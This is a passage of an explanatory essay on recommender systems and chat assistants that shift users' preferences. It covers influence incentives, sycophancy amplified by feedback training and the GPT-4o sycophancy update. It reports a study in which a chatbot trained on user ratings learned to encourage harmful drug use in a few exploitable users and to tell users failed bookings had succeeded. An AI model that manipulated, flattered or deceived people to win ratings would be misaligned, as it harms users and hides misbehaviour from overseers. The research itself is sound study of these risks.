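Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Engineers train several learners in separate copies of the same environment and move every learner to the next copy after each round. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. If there are more learners than rounds between selections, no learner returns in time to benefit from its own changes.

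Context swapping brought failures in both tests down to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. In the news simulation, context swapping made no significant difference to how much readers changed under population-based training, and without population-based training it mostly hindered learning. The researchers think this is because the copies became different from one another, so that a good recommendation in one was a bad one in another. That is discouraging for a music service, whose listeners differ from the start and which depends on treating them differently.

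Later papers studied other forms of this problem. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, including Krueger, 2023) examined how to define and measure manipulation that a system's designers never intended. In simulations for *Steering the Herd* (2025), a language model that controlled the information reaching other simulated agents acted strategically to steer public opinion. That work concerns beliefs, which are only part of a preference state. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on changing preferences provided a more general model.

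### When the standard of evaluation moves

The usual model of a system that acts repeatedly is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how the state changes after each action, and a reward function R that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which adds a set of possible preference states, 𝒰:

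⟨S, 𝒰, A, T, R_u⟩.

T(s′, u′ | s, u, a) is the probability that, after action a, the outside world moves from state s to s′ and the person's preference state moves from u to u′. R_u(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in preference state u would give to that step. So the system's actions can change both the world and the preferences by which the person judges the result.

In performative prediction, a predictive model changes the data, but the measure of error stays the same. In the new model, the standard of evaluation also changes. The same listener might give a home page full of saxophone music a 2 in January and a 9 in June. A system can therefore raise its score by serving people's existing preferences or by changing those preferences to favor what it does.

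R_u also lets a person in one state judge events that happen in another, so the January listener can judge June's home page. The two versions of her may disagree, and choosing the best policy then requires deciding whose scores count. If engineers instead treat u as part of the state of the world and use a single reward function, the obvious way to do it is to have each version of the person judge her own moment. This decides whose scores count without anyone having discussed it.

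Carroll and colleagues call that choice real-time reward, and they compare it with seven others. It adds up the scores that the person gives at the time:

total reward = Σ R_{uₜ}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0, 1, …, H − 1.

H is the horizon, the number of steps that count. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to collect more reward over a series of steps, come close to this. Their reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and a user clicks on what she wants at that moment.

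### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The table gives his score for each action.

| Bob's preference state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
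| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts in his natural state, so he always scores the first conspiracy theory at −100. After that he is a conspiracy theorist and scores each later one at 100.

| Horizon (steps) | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| 4 | 40 | −100 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 200 |

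A system with a horizon of two steps leaves Bob alone. Once the horizon reaches three, the system gains more by converting him, which turns him into someone he would not have wanted to become. Mixing the two actions never does better than using the better one throughout.

If Bob objected more strongly, the system would only need a longer horizon to gain by converting him. Even if he scored the first conspiracy theory at −1,000, it would gain over any horizon of 13 steps or more. His natural self objects once and his converted self approves at every later step, so the total approval eventually outweighs any fixed objection.

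Even if the scores are right, Carroll and colleagues argue, converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist for his own good assumes that the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale, so that 100 points from one can make up for 100 lost by the other. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can compare a person's well-being across such changes. Letting the natural Bob score his objection high enough to outweigh everything that followed would not help, because the converted Bob would be entitled to raise his scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

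The example shows that a system can gain by changing someone against his wishes, even if it only adds up his own reactions. The researchers chose the scores, so the example can't be used to estimate how often real systems face such a choice.

### Influence incentives

To say that a system influenced Bob, one has to say what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a policy that always does nothing, π_noop, and call the changes that would occur under it the natural evolution of the person's preferences. A policy influences someone if it makes the possible paths of their preference state more or less likely than they would be under π_noop. An objective has an influence incentive if

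P(u₀, …, u_{H−1} | π\*) ≠ P(u₀, …, u_{H−1} | π_noop)

for every policy π\* that is optimal under it. If even one of the best policies leaves the natural evolution alone, the objective has no influence incentive. Under real-time reward, Bob's case has none at two steps and has one at three.

The definition of an influence incentive is meant to include side effects. Suppose engineers reward a system only for acting as randomly as possible, and random actions happen to change what people want. Every optimal policy then changes what people want, so there is an influence incentive, even though the system gains nothing from the change. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier defined a narrower control incentive, which exists only if the system could do better or worse through the change itself. The broader definition protects users better, since unintended influence can harm them too. But it doesn't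 distinguish preference changes that raise the system's score from those that merely accompany a high score, and engineers need to know which kind they have in order to remove the cause.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that long horizons can create influence incentives under real-time reward. Their theorem covers cases that meet these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and nothing happens by chance.
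- The person has two possible preference states and starts in the natural one.
- A particular action, in a situation that the system can reach, moves the person to the other state for good.
- After that move, some policy earns a higher average reward per step in the long run than any policy that never makes the move.

If all of these hold, there is an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. The proof works because changing someone loses a limited number of points, while the gain continues for as long as the system runs. If the change loses C points in total and then gains g more points per step, it raises the total over H steps once gH is greater than C. Bob's case doesn't strictly qualify, because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is the same. Always showing conspiracies earns 100H − 200 points and doing nothing earns 10H, so converting him gives the higher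 total when 90H is more than 200.

The theorem doesn't define how long is long enough, and its result depends mostly on the last condition, which holds only when the changed person gives higher scores. If a listener would be just as pleased with jazz as she now is with a mixture, the service gains nothing in the long run by converting her.

### Shorter horizons are not always safer

Researchers had disagreed about how long a system's horizon should be. Krueger and colleagues favoured systems that consider only the present, since such a system has no incentive to make its future task easier. Others had found incentives to influence people even at a horizon of one step, or suggested that a longer horizon could remove some of them. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

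A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty conversations to win someone over to a new ideology, a system trained on episodes of five conversations can't learn to do it. A longer horizon can also let the gains from influence outweigh the losses, as it did in Bob's case between the second step and the third.

The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can include costs that a short one leaves out. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement than an honest one, but the user then becomes disillusioned and responds less to later recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user who trusts the service gives 5 points for honest news and 8 for clickbait, but after one piece of clickbait gives only 2 for anything. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait and earns 8 + 9 × 2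 = 26 points over ten steps. A system that looks two steps ahead compares clickbait now, which leads to 8 + 2 = 10 points, with news now and clickbait next, which leads to 5 + 8 = 13. It serves news, repeats the calculation at each step, and earns 50 points over the ten steps, so the shorter horizon is worse for both the user and the company.

According to Carroll and colleagues, clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, and its tests were successful. But a longer horizon could give the system an incentive for another kind of influence, such as encouraging addictive habits. An incentive can also appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's constructed cases, influence becomes possible at a horizon of two steps, starts to benefit the system at six and stops benefiting it at 16. In another, the system gains from influence at every odd horizon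 and at no even one. Real services are unlikely to be that strange, but engineers have no general rule for which horizon is safe.

Engineers may not know what horizon their system has. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching during that session and picking the video with the highest prediction. Retraining can give this seemingly one-step method a longer horizon. After engineers retrain the system, its predictions reflect sessions in which it also chose the later videos. Picking the highest new prediction then improves on the old choices, and the next round of predictions reflects that improvement. Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this leads to the same policy as planning the whole session in advance.

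Ordinary retraining can therefore reveal an incentive that a single round of training would have hidden, much as selection did in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. This happens only if the model predicts a long-term outcome. A model that predicts the next click will keep optimizing for the short term however often engineers retrain it, but one that predicts whether a customer will still subscribe next year may not. In practice, accurate long-term predictions are hard to make, users change for other reasons, and services reorder their recommendations to add variety. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet studied how much these factors weaken the effect.

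### People who are easy to change or easy to satisfy

Classification affects how much a system can gain. Krueger and colleagues point out that if some types of user are easier to predict than others, a recommender can improve its accuracy by driving the rest away. The same reasoning applies to types that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues give an example based on Overcooked, a kitchen video game, in which a robot helps a human player who may enjoy putting onions into pots or delivering finished soups. Each soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so a player who loves onions gets three enjoyable moments per soup, while one who loves deliveries gets one. Players also come to like whatever they do. If the robot's reward includes the player's enjoyment, the robot gains by keeping the plates away from a player who loves deliveries until she gives up and starts carrying onions.

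A system can gain by giving a person preferences that are easier to satisfy, even if she never wants them. In another of the paper's examples, a person initially gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Once influenced, she gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. She would rather be left alone in both states. But over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains because she scores both options higher once influenced.

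Neither paper calculates how much more a system gains if it can predict who is easy to change. This extension of Bob's example is an inference from their models, not a published result. Suppose a service has 100 users who all start with Bob's natural preferences. Ten would convert as he does, and the other ninety would go on scoring every conspiracy theory at −100. If the service has to treat everyone alike, showing conspiracy theories never raises its total score at any horizon, because the losses from the ninety exceed the gains from the ten. If a classifier identifies the ten in advance, converting them raises the total score when the horizon is at least three steps, and the other ninety never see a conspiracy theory.

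Without a classifier, the service could still show everyone one conspiracy theory and continue only with the people who converted. It would lose 110 points on each of the other ninety, who score −100 instead of 10, so it gains from the experiment only if the horizon is at least 14 steps. Knowing whom to target cuts that minimum to three steps, so a short horizon gives less protection when a system knows its users well. Targeted influence would also be hard to see in an average over all users, since nine in ten would be unaffected.

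This matters only if people differ in how easily a system can change them. Participants in the joke experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues differed widely in this, at least in the ratings they gave. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes a closer case, in which researchers trained a language model to get a thumbs-up from users. The model's harmful behaviour was very rare, and one of the users who received it was a man whose drug addiction was recorded in the model's memory.

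## Does this happen when language models learn from human feedback?

The man with the drug addiction was a simulated user, played by a second language model. But commercial chat assistants also keep notes about real people, and some companies train their models on those people's reactions. Whether this completes the loop depends mostly on whether people's preferences change and whether later models learn from the change. Researchers have studied each step separately, in different systems and with different people.

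### What ChatGPT writes down about its users

ChatGPT's memory feature saves short statements about a user and supplies them to the model in later conversations. A statement such as "User likes Nirvana" classifies a person much as the label "jazz fan" does, except that users can read and delete it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these statements from the chat histories of 80 people, who had obtained their histories under European data-protection law and donated them for research.

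ChatGPT saved 96 per cent of the statements without a request from the user, such as "remember" or "note that". About half of all the statements described something psychological. Nearly three-quarters of those, or almost two in five statements overall, recorded a desire, which the researchers define broadly to include preferences and goals.

Most of the statements matched what people had said. The researchers had another language model compare each statement with the user's history, and it rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. The Nirvana statement was rated weakly supported because the user had only asked for bands like Nirvana. If ChatGPT later suggested more music like Nirvana's, it would be acting on a guess, as the music service did in the jazz listener's first week.

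Memory could also produce a small loop without any retraining. A saved statement affects ChatGPT's next answers, the answers affect what the person asks for, and ChatGPT saves new statements from those requests. Dash and colleagues found that the wording of the statements overlapped more with a user's history when the comparison included memories from earlier conversations, which suggests that old memories may influence new ones. This is weak evidence because a longer text will contain more matching words by chance.

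### Learning about oneself or giving way

People may change their minds about themselves after reading what an AI has concluded about them. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) showed 20 employees of one large organisation an AI's ratings of how they communicate. Their system, ASPECT, uses a language model to describe a person's communication style so that an AI agent can later write in that style. It used 90 days of each employee's meeting transcripts and messages to rate them from 1 to 5 on 92 statements, such as "I like to talk a lot". The employees rated themselves on the same statements, then compared the two sets of ratings trait by trait, alongside excerpts that the system offered as evidence.

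The paper gives two different counts of the results. In one passage, people sought a middle ground between their own rating and the AI's in 99 of 411 comparisons, or 24 per cent. The full breakdown is more cautious:

| Outcome | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| The person rejected the AI's rating | 142 |
| The two already agreed | 141 |
| Unclear | 55 |
| They settled on a middle ground | 42 |
| The person adopted the AI's rating | 31 |

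By this count, which the researchers call approximate, people moved at least part of the way toward the AI in 73 of the 215 disagreements with a clear outcome, or about a third, and kept their own view in the rest.

Some participants who changed their ratings had learned something. One had said they didn't make other people laugh very often and was surprised to see evidence that they did. Another had rated themselves low on ingratiation because they thought it meant sycophancy. This participant chose a rating of 2 to 3, still below the AI's 4, after learning that the system counted routine compliments, which changed their understanding of the word more than their view of themselves.

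Other cases look more like people deferring to the AI. On preciseness, a group of traits that includes being structured and concise, the AI's ratings were on average 1.69 points higher than people's own. The researchers think this gap came partly from a flaw in the method, since people polish what they write at work. Yet one participant, after reading examples of their own structured messages, concluded that "maybe I'm just a little harsh on myself". If the AI's ratings were inflated, people who came to agree with them were accepting a flattering mistake. They couldn't have discovered it from the excerpts, because the system had searched for examples of each trait and not for counterexamples.

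Researchers could test whether people learn from ratings or simply defer to them by showing some people deliberately altered ratings, as Adomavicius and colleagues did with television programmes. Shang and colleagues did not show anyone altered ratings, and each person took part in a single two-hour session. Their study also concerned how people describe their manner at work, so it can't show that anyone came to want something new.

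### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

The best evidence that an assistant can change what people want comes from a much larger trial. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to different versions of one language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had personal experiences, while the colder ones were formal and distant. The researchers adjusted the warmth in small steps by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity or subtracting it.

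At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm version were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who had talked to a cold one, by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale after adjusting for their answers before the trial. They had also felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6.0 points. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later the warmth of their version made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companionship. The change therefore seems to require repeated use.

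Meanwhile, people enjoyed the warm versions less and less. After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Addiction researchers distinguish wanting something from liking it, and 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. The warm versions had no discernible effect on people's emotional or social health.

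Random assignment rules out the possibility that lonely people chose the warm versions. The companionship result still reflects only what people said they intended to do, and some of the gap may have arisen because the cold versions put people off. The researchers also let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Forty-four per cent did, but on average the warm versions didn't produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

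The trial provides good evidence that an assistant's manner can change what people want from AI, but this effect needn't depend on classifying them. In the trial's closest test of classification, some participants used a version that could draw on their earlier chats. They noticed the difference, but it had little or no effect on most outcomes, so there is much less evidence that an assistant's knowledge of a particular person changes what that person wants from AI.

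An assistant can also change a person's beliefs in a way that improves its own ratings. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's response. Sycophantic responses, which took the person's side, raised people's belief that they were in the right by 2.1 points on the study's rating scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.3 points. People also rated these responses as better and said they were more likely to use the AI again, so a company collecting ratings would have recorded higher scores for the responses that changed people's minds.

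### How a small bias becomes a habit of agreeing

Researchers had noticed that models often become more sycophantic after training on human feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this can happen. The numbers in this example are invented. A user wrongly writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the model agrees in 20 per cent of its answers before training on feedback.

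1. Annotators compare an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the mistake. They choose the agreeing one 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because it seems kinder or because they believe the same thing.
2. The reward model turns this preference into scores. Under the standard formula, a 60 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. This lead is the reward tilt.
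3. Policy training makes high-scoring answers more common. In its idealised form, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. The odds of agreeing start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. With β = 1 they rise to 0.375, so the model agrees 27 per cent of the time. With β = 5 it agrees about 65 per cent of the time.

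A modest preference among annotators for agreement can produce a model that usually agrees with a mistake. The result depends heavily on the starting model, because training would have nothing to amplify if that model never agreed with the mistake.

Real answers vary in quality, so the general condition uses an average. Let P be the chance that annotators prefer a particular agreeing answer to a particular correcting one. If their choices fit the standard formula, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when

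B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) > 0,

where the average covers all such pairs. Winning most comparisons isn't enough. Suppose nine out of ten corrections lose to agreement by 60 to 40, but the tenth is so good that it wins 99 times in 100. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of all comparisons, yet B is about −0.09, and light training would make the model agree less often. Under heavy training, the few answers with the very highest scores matter most, so the average may no longer predict the direction.

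Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, and the correcting answers did on the rest. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, the model agreed more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and less often on the others, as the theory predicts.

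The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The researchers derive the smallest penalty that stops the model from agreeing more than it did before training. In the example, this is 0.41 points, which brings agreement back to 20 per cent. They prove that the penalty otherwise changes the result of training as little as possible, but they haven't tried it in training. The correction requires a program that can reliably recognise false beliefs and agreement with them. It wouldn't help with tastes, since a listener who says she likes jazz hasn't made a mistake.

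The model will learn to flatter even if the annotators' bias stays the same throughout training. Sycophancy is therefore good evidence that feedback shapes models, but it isn't by itself evidence of the whole loop, in which models also change people's preferences.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

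OpenAI's update made several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to memory, and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

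In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports this, because the warm versions had their largest advantage in the first conversation. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But it could also lengthen the system's horizon, and as Bob's case showed, a system with a longer horizon can be rewarded for changing what satisfies people.

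OpenAI's account is good evidence that users' ratings can help push an assistant toward pleasing them, although the company didn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The account contains no evidence that users' preferences had shifted, and the update was live for only a few days.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more controlled test. The researchers trained versions of an assistant partly to earn more "Love" reactions from users, then randomly assigned users to different versions. A version trained with moderate weight on these reactions received them 9.7 per cent more often than the original. A version trained with heavy weight on them received them 28 per cent more often, but it also showed visible reward hacking, collecting reactions in ways its designers didn't intend.

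The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. In the UK trial, people who discussed emotional subjects ended up wanting AI companionship 7.5 points more than people who discussed politics. Training on users' reactions may therefore change an assistant most in the conversations where what people want is easiest to change. This is an inference from two separate studies, neither of which tested it.

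### When people ask for different things

Feedback can also change because people bring different tasks to an assistant once they have seen what it can do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which 100 people use an old model and 100 use a new one to write a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90 per cent of the time. The new model's drafts are usually excellent, so most of its users trust it with a difficult email next, while most users of the old model ask for another routine one. The new model succeeds with 70 per cent of difficult emails and the old one with 30 per cent. But because the new model receives many more difficult emails, its success rate over the two rounds of emails is 81 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the old one.

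A company that chose between the two models by their success rates in live use would keep the worse one. Li points out that a model could also raise its score by steering users toward easier requests, much like the recommender that gains by making its users more predictable. Repeatedly keeping whichever version scores best with live users is also a kind of selection, and in tests by Krueger and colleagues, selection could favour influence that ordinary training did not. Nobody seems to have checked whether selection has this effect in chat assistants.

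### Paid raters, users and the few who are easy to exploit

Whether the loop can close depends a great deal on who gives the feedback.

| | Paid raters | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompt? | Usually somebody else | Usually the person giving the rating |
| What can the model know about the rater? | Usually nothing | The conversation, and sometimes saved memories |
| When does the feedback arrive? | Sometimes in a single batch | For as long as people use the product |
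| Could the assistant have changed the rater? | Only if the rater also uses it | Yes |

Users' ratings can carry changes in their preferences into the next version of a model, unlike a single batch of judgements from paid raters. Users' ratings may also be more biased. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that reward models learn more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs.

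Users' feedback also lets a model treat different people differently. This was the main finding of the experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). In each round, a small language model talked to simulated users, who gave it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers retrained it on those ratings before the next round.

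At first, every user was exploitable by design. In conversations that resembled therapy, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged them. The chatbot had begun with safety training and normally gave sensible advice, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage these users. It also learned to tell users that a travel booking had gone through when the booking system had failed, since they couldn't see the error.

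The researchers then repeated the therapy conversations with only 2 per cent of users exploitable. The model learned to encourage harm in those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart by background information in their conversations, which suggested, for instance, that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The result didn't depend on that particular clue. A model that knows nothing about its paid raters can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general.

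Targeting also made the problem hard to notice, because the model trained with 2 per cent exploitable users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Removing harmful conversations from the training data sometimes backfired. In the booking task, removing them stopped the model from lying about success, but it learned to talk people out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

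The users were simulated, and they rated answers the same way in every round. The experiments therefore show a model learning to exploit weaknesses that people already have. One setting came closer to a preference shift. Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. More of them tried it, and they rated the model's later answers higher because the simulation made the experience pleasant. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. They didn't test real users because doing so would be costly and could raise ethical problems, but they argue that the results matter if even a small minority of people rate answers this way.

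### Retraining on the answers that survive

Feedback can also return to models through their training text. People share the answers they like, and developers may train later models on them. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens if this continues indefinitely. In each round, the model's owner selects some of its outputs and trains a new model on them. The public then selects some of the new model's outputs, for instance by upvoting or sharing them, and these join the data for the next round.

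Both sides choose outputs using the same formula that turns reward scores into preferences, extended to larger groups. When the groups are large, each selection multiplies the odds of one kind of answer over another by e^d, where d is the first kind's lead in score. Repeated selection therefore lets even a small preference eliminate almost everything else. With a lead of one point, even odds become nearly 3 to 1 after one selection and 148 to 1 after five.

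Which answers remain depends on how far the owner and the public agree. If they have the same favourites, only those remain, so perfect agreement reduces variety. If the owner's favourites are short answers and the public's are funny ones, only answers that are both short and funny remain. If their favourites don't overlap at all, the owner limits which answers are possible and the public chooses among them. In a test with GPT-2, an early language model, the owner preferred answers of three or four words, the public preferred five or six, and the answers settled at about four.

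Falahati and colleagues also prove that, if the two sides have different favourites, such a process can't meet three conditions at once: preserving what only one side likes best, giving both sides equal influence, and reaching the same result from any starting point. The theorem depends on their formula for how people choose and assumes that the original human data eventually become a negligible part of the training set. Companies can avoid this by continuing to add human writing.

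The theory assumes that preferences never change, and Falahati and colleagues leave to future research the possibility that models shape the people who judge them. If the public grew used to four-word answers and came to prefer them, the answers it liked best would fall within the owner's limits. A survey would then show complete agreement between owner and public, but not that the public had adapted to the owner.

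### The nearest thing to evidence for the whole loop

No study appears to have followed one group of people through all four links with an assistant in real use. Kirk and colleagues changed what people wanted but didn't retrain the model on their reactions, while Williams and colleagues retrained a model repeatedly on users who stayed the same. Researchers can still only infer, by combining such studies, that changed users change the next assistant, which then changes them further.

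Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They suggest that people and language models can reinforce each other's beliefs until a whole population settles on a false one. In their mathematical model, an AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. The AI learns from everyone's opinions and announces its conclusion, and each person treats that conclusion as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own opinion. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their increased confidence.

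The result depends on how much the two sides trust each other. If M people use the AI, it gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each of them gives its conclusion a weight of λ₂, then the group fails to reach the truth whenever

M × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough. A weight of 1 would mean trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues add that people usually give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other outside sources of knowledge work against the loop.

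Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. After OpenAI released some new versions trained on more recent human data, the range of concepts in people's messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower. In other cases the range grew over time, perhaps because people were finding more uses for the models. The researchers call the drops the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs.

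The timing fits their hypothesis, but they didn't control who used which version. What people type also doesn't reliably show what they believe or want. Users may only have learned which requests the new version handled well, like the people with emails to write.

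## Once preferences have changed, which should the system serve?

Suppose researchers followed a group of people through the whole loop and found that an assistant had changed what they wanted. The company would still have to choose what to train the next version on. Its older data would reflect what people wanted before the change, and its newer data what they wanted afterward.

More data might not settle which preferences to serve, since the company could already be sure what people wanted at both times. In January the jazz listener might sincerely say that she never wants a home page full of saxophone music, even if she comes to like it. In June she might say, just as sincerely, that she wants nothing else and wishes the service had started recommending it sooner.

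### Two versions of Bob, and Diana on the couch

Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best according to every preference state the person could reach. In their model of changing preferences, no policy π maximises the expected total of R_u for every u in 𝒰. Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, is a clear case. If one version of him judges all of three steps, the totals are:

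| Who judges | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | −300 | 300 |

Each version of Bob wants his own policy to apply even when he is the other version. In the model, the system already has both sets of scores and exact information about how its actions change Bob, so better measurement can't remove the disagreement.

The scores alone don't justify siding with the natural Bob, though most people probably would. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same scores, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana dislikes nudges as much as the natural Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and energised Diana wants them as much as the converted Bob wants conspiracy theories. Here many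 people would side with the changed version, though others would call the nudge paternalistic. A rule that uses only the scores and how they change has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so if it is wrong to convert Bob and right to nudge Diana, the rule gets one of them wrong.

One could reply that the model leaves out something important, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete but doubt that engineers could complete it, because they would have to get people to express everything relevant in their scores. A social media service influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, so its designers would also need a single objective that handled every case acceptably.

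### The same kidney patients, two weeks later

Answers also change when no AI system is trying to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. They made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions spread over at most two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered so that people wouldn't remember them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

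On average, these 404 people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. The maximum possible is 50 per cent, because a person's usual answer is the one they give at least half the time. People were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and changed their answers more when the facts were evenly split.

Some of this must be hesitation, since the figure counts changes within a session as well as between days. To look for changes in how people decided, the researchers fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often the models agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). The change was larger for some people. The researchers compared 153 participants who were in the less stable half on both measures (repeated answers and fitted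 models) with 147 who were in the more stable half on both. Neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. For that group, models trained on one session also became less accurate over the following sessions in three of four tests.

The most stable participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taking shortcuts, in which case an AI system should learn from their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should learn from the later ones. Methods exist for giving recent choices more weight and for ignoring noisy ones, but engineers would need to know which explanation was right. Keswani and colleagues conclude that engineers can't tell this from choices alone and should also ask people for their reasons.

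Two weeks is a short time, and nobody's life depended on the answers, so the study is weak evidence of how far people's values move over years. Asking people for their reasons would help distinguish answers that changed through fatigue from those that changed through reflection. It would help less with Bob, because both versions of him have reasons for their preferences.

### Eight ways to choose whose scores count

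When a system can change people, its training objective determines whose scores count, even if nobody makes that choice deliberately. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, rₜ(u) is the score a person in preference state u gives step t, and P_noop is a probability calculated as if the system did nothing.

| Objective | What the system maximises | The idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
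| Real-time | Σ rₜ(uₜ) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it |
| Final | Σ rₜ(u_H) | People judge best in hindsight |
| Initial | Σ rₜ(u₀) | Changing people gains nothing if their new scores don't count |
| Natural-shift | Σₜ Σᵤ P_noop(uₜ = u) · rₜ(u) | People should be able to change as they would have without the system |
| Constrained real-time | Σ rₜ(uₜ), using only policies that leave the natural evolution unchanged | Real-time scores are safe once influence is impossible |
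| Myopic | rₜ(uₜ), for the current step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone |
| Privileged | Σ rₜ(u\*), where u\* is a preference state that somebody has judged correct | Some versions of a person judge better than others |
| Unambiguously desirable | No total: find a policy that every reachable u scores at least as high as inaction, and that can't be improved for one u without a loss for another | No version of the person should be worse off because the system exists |

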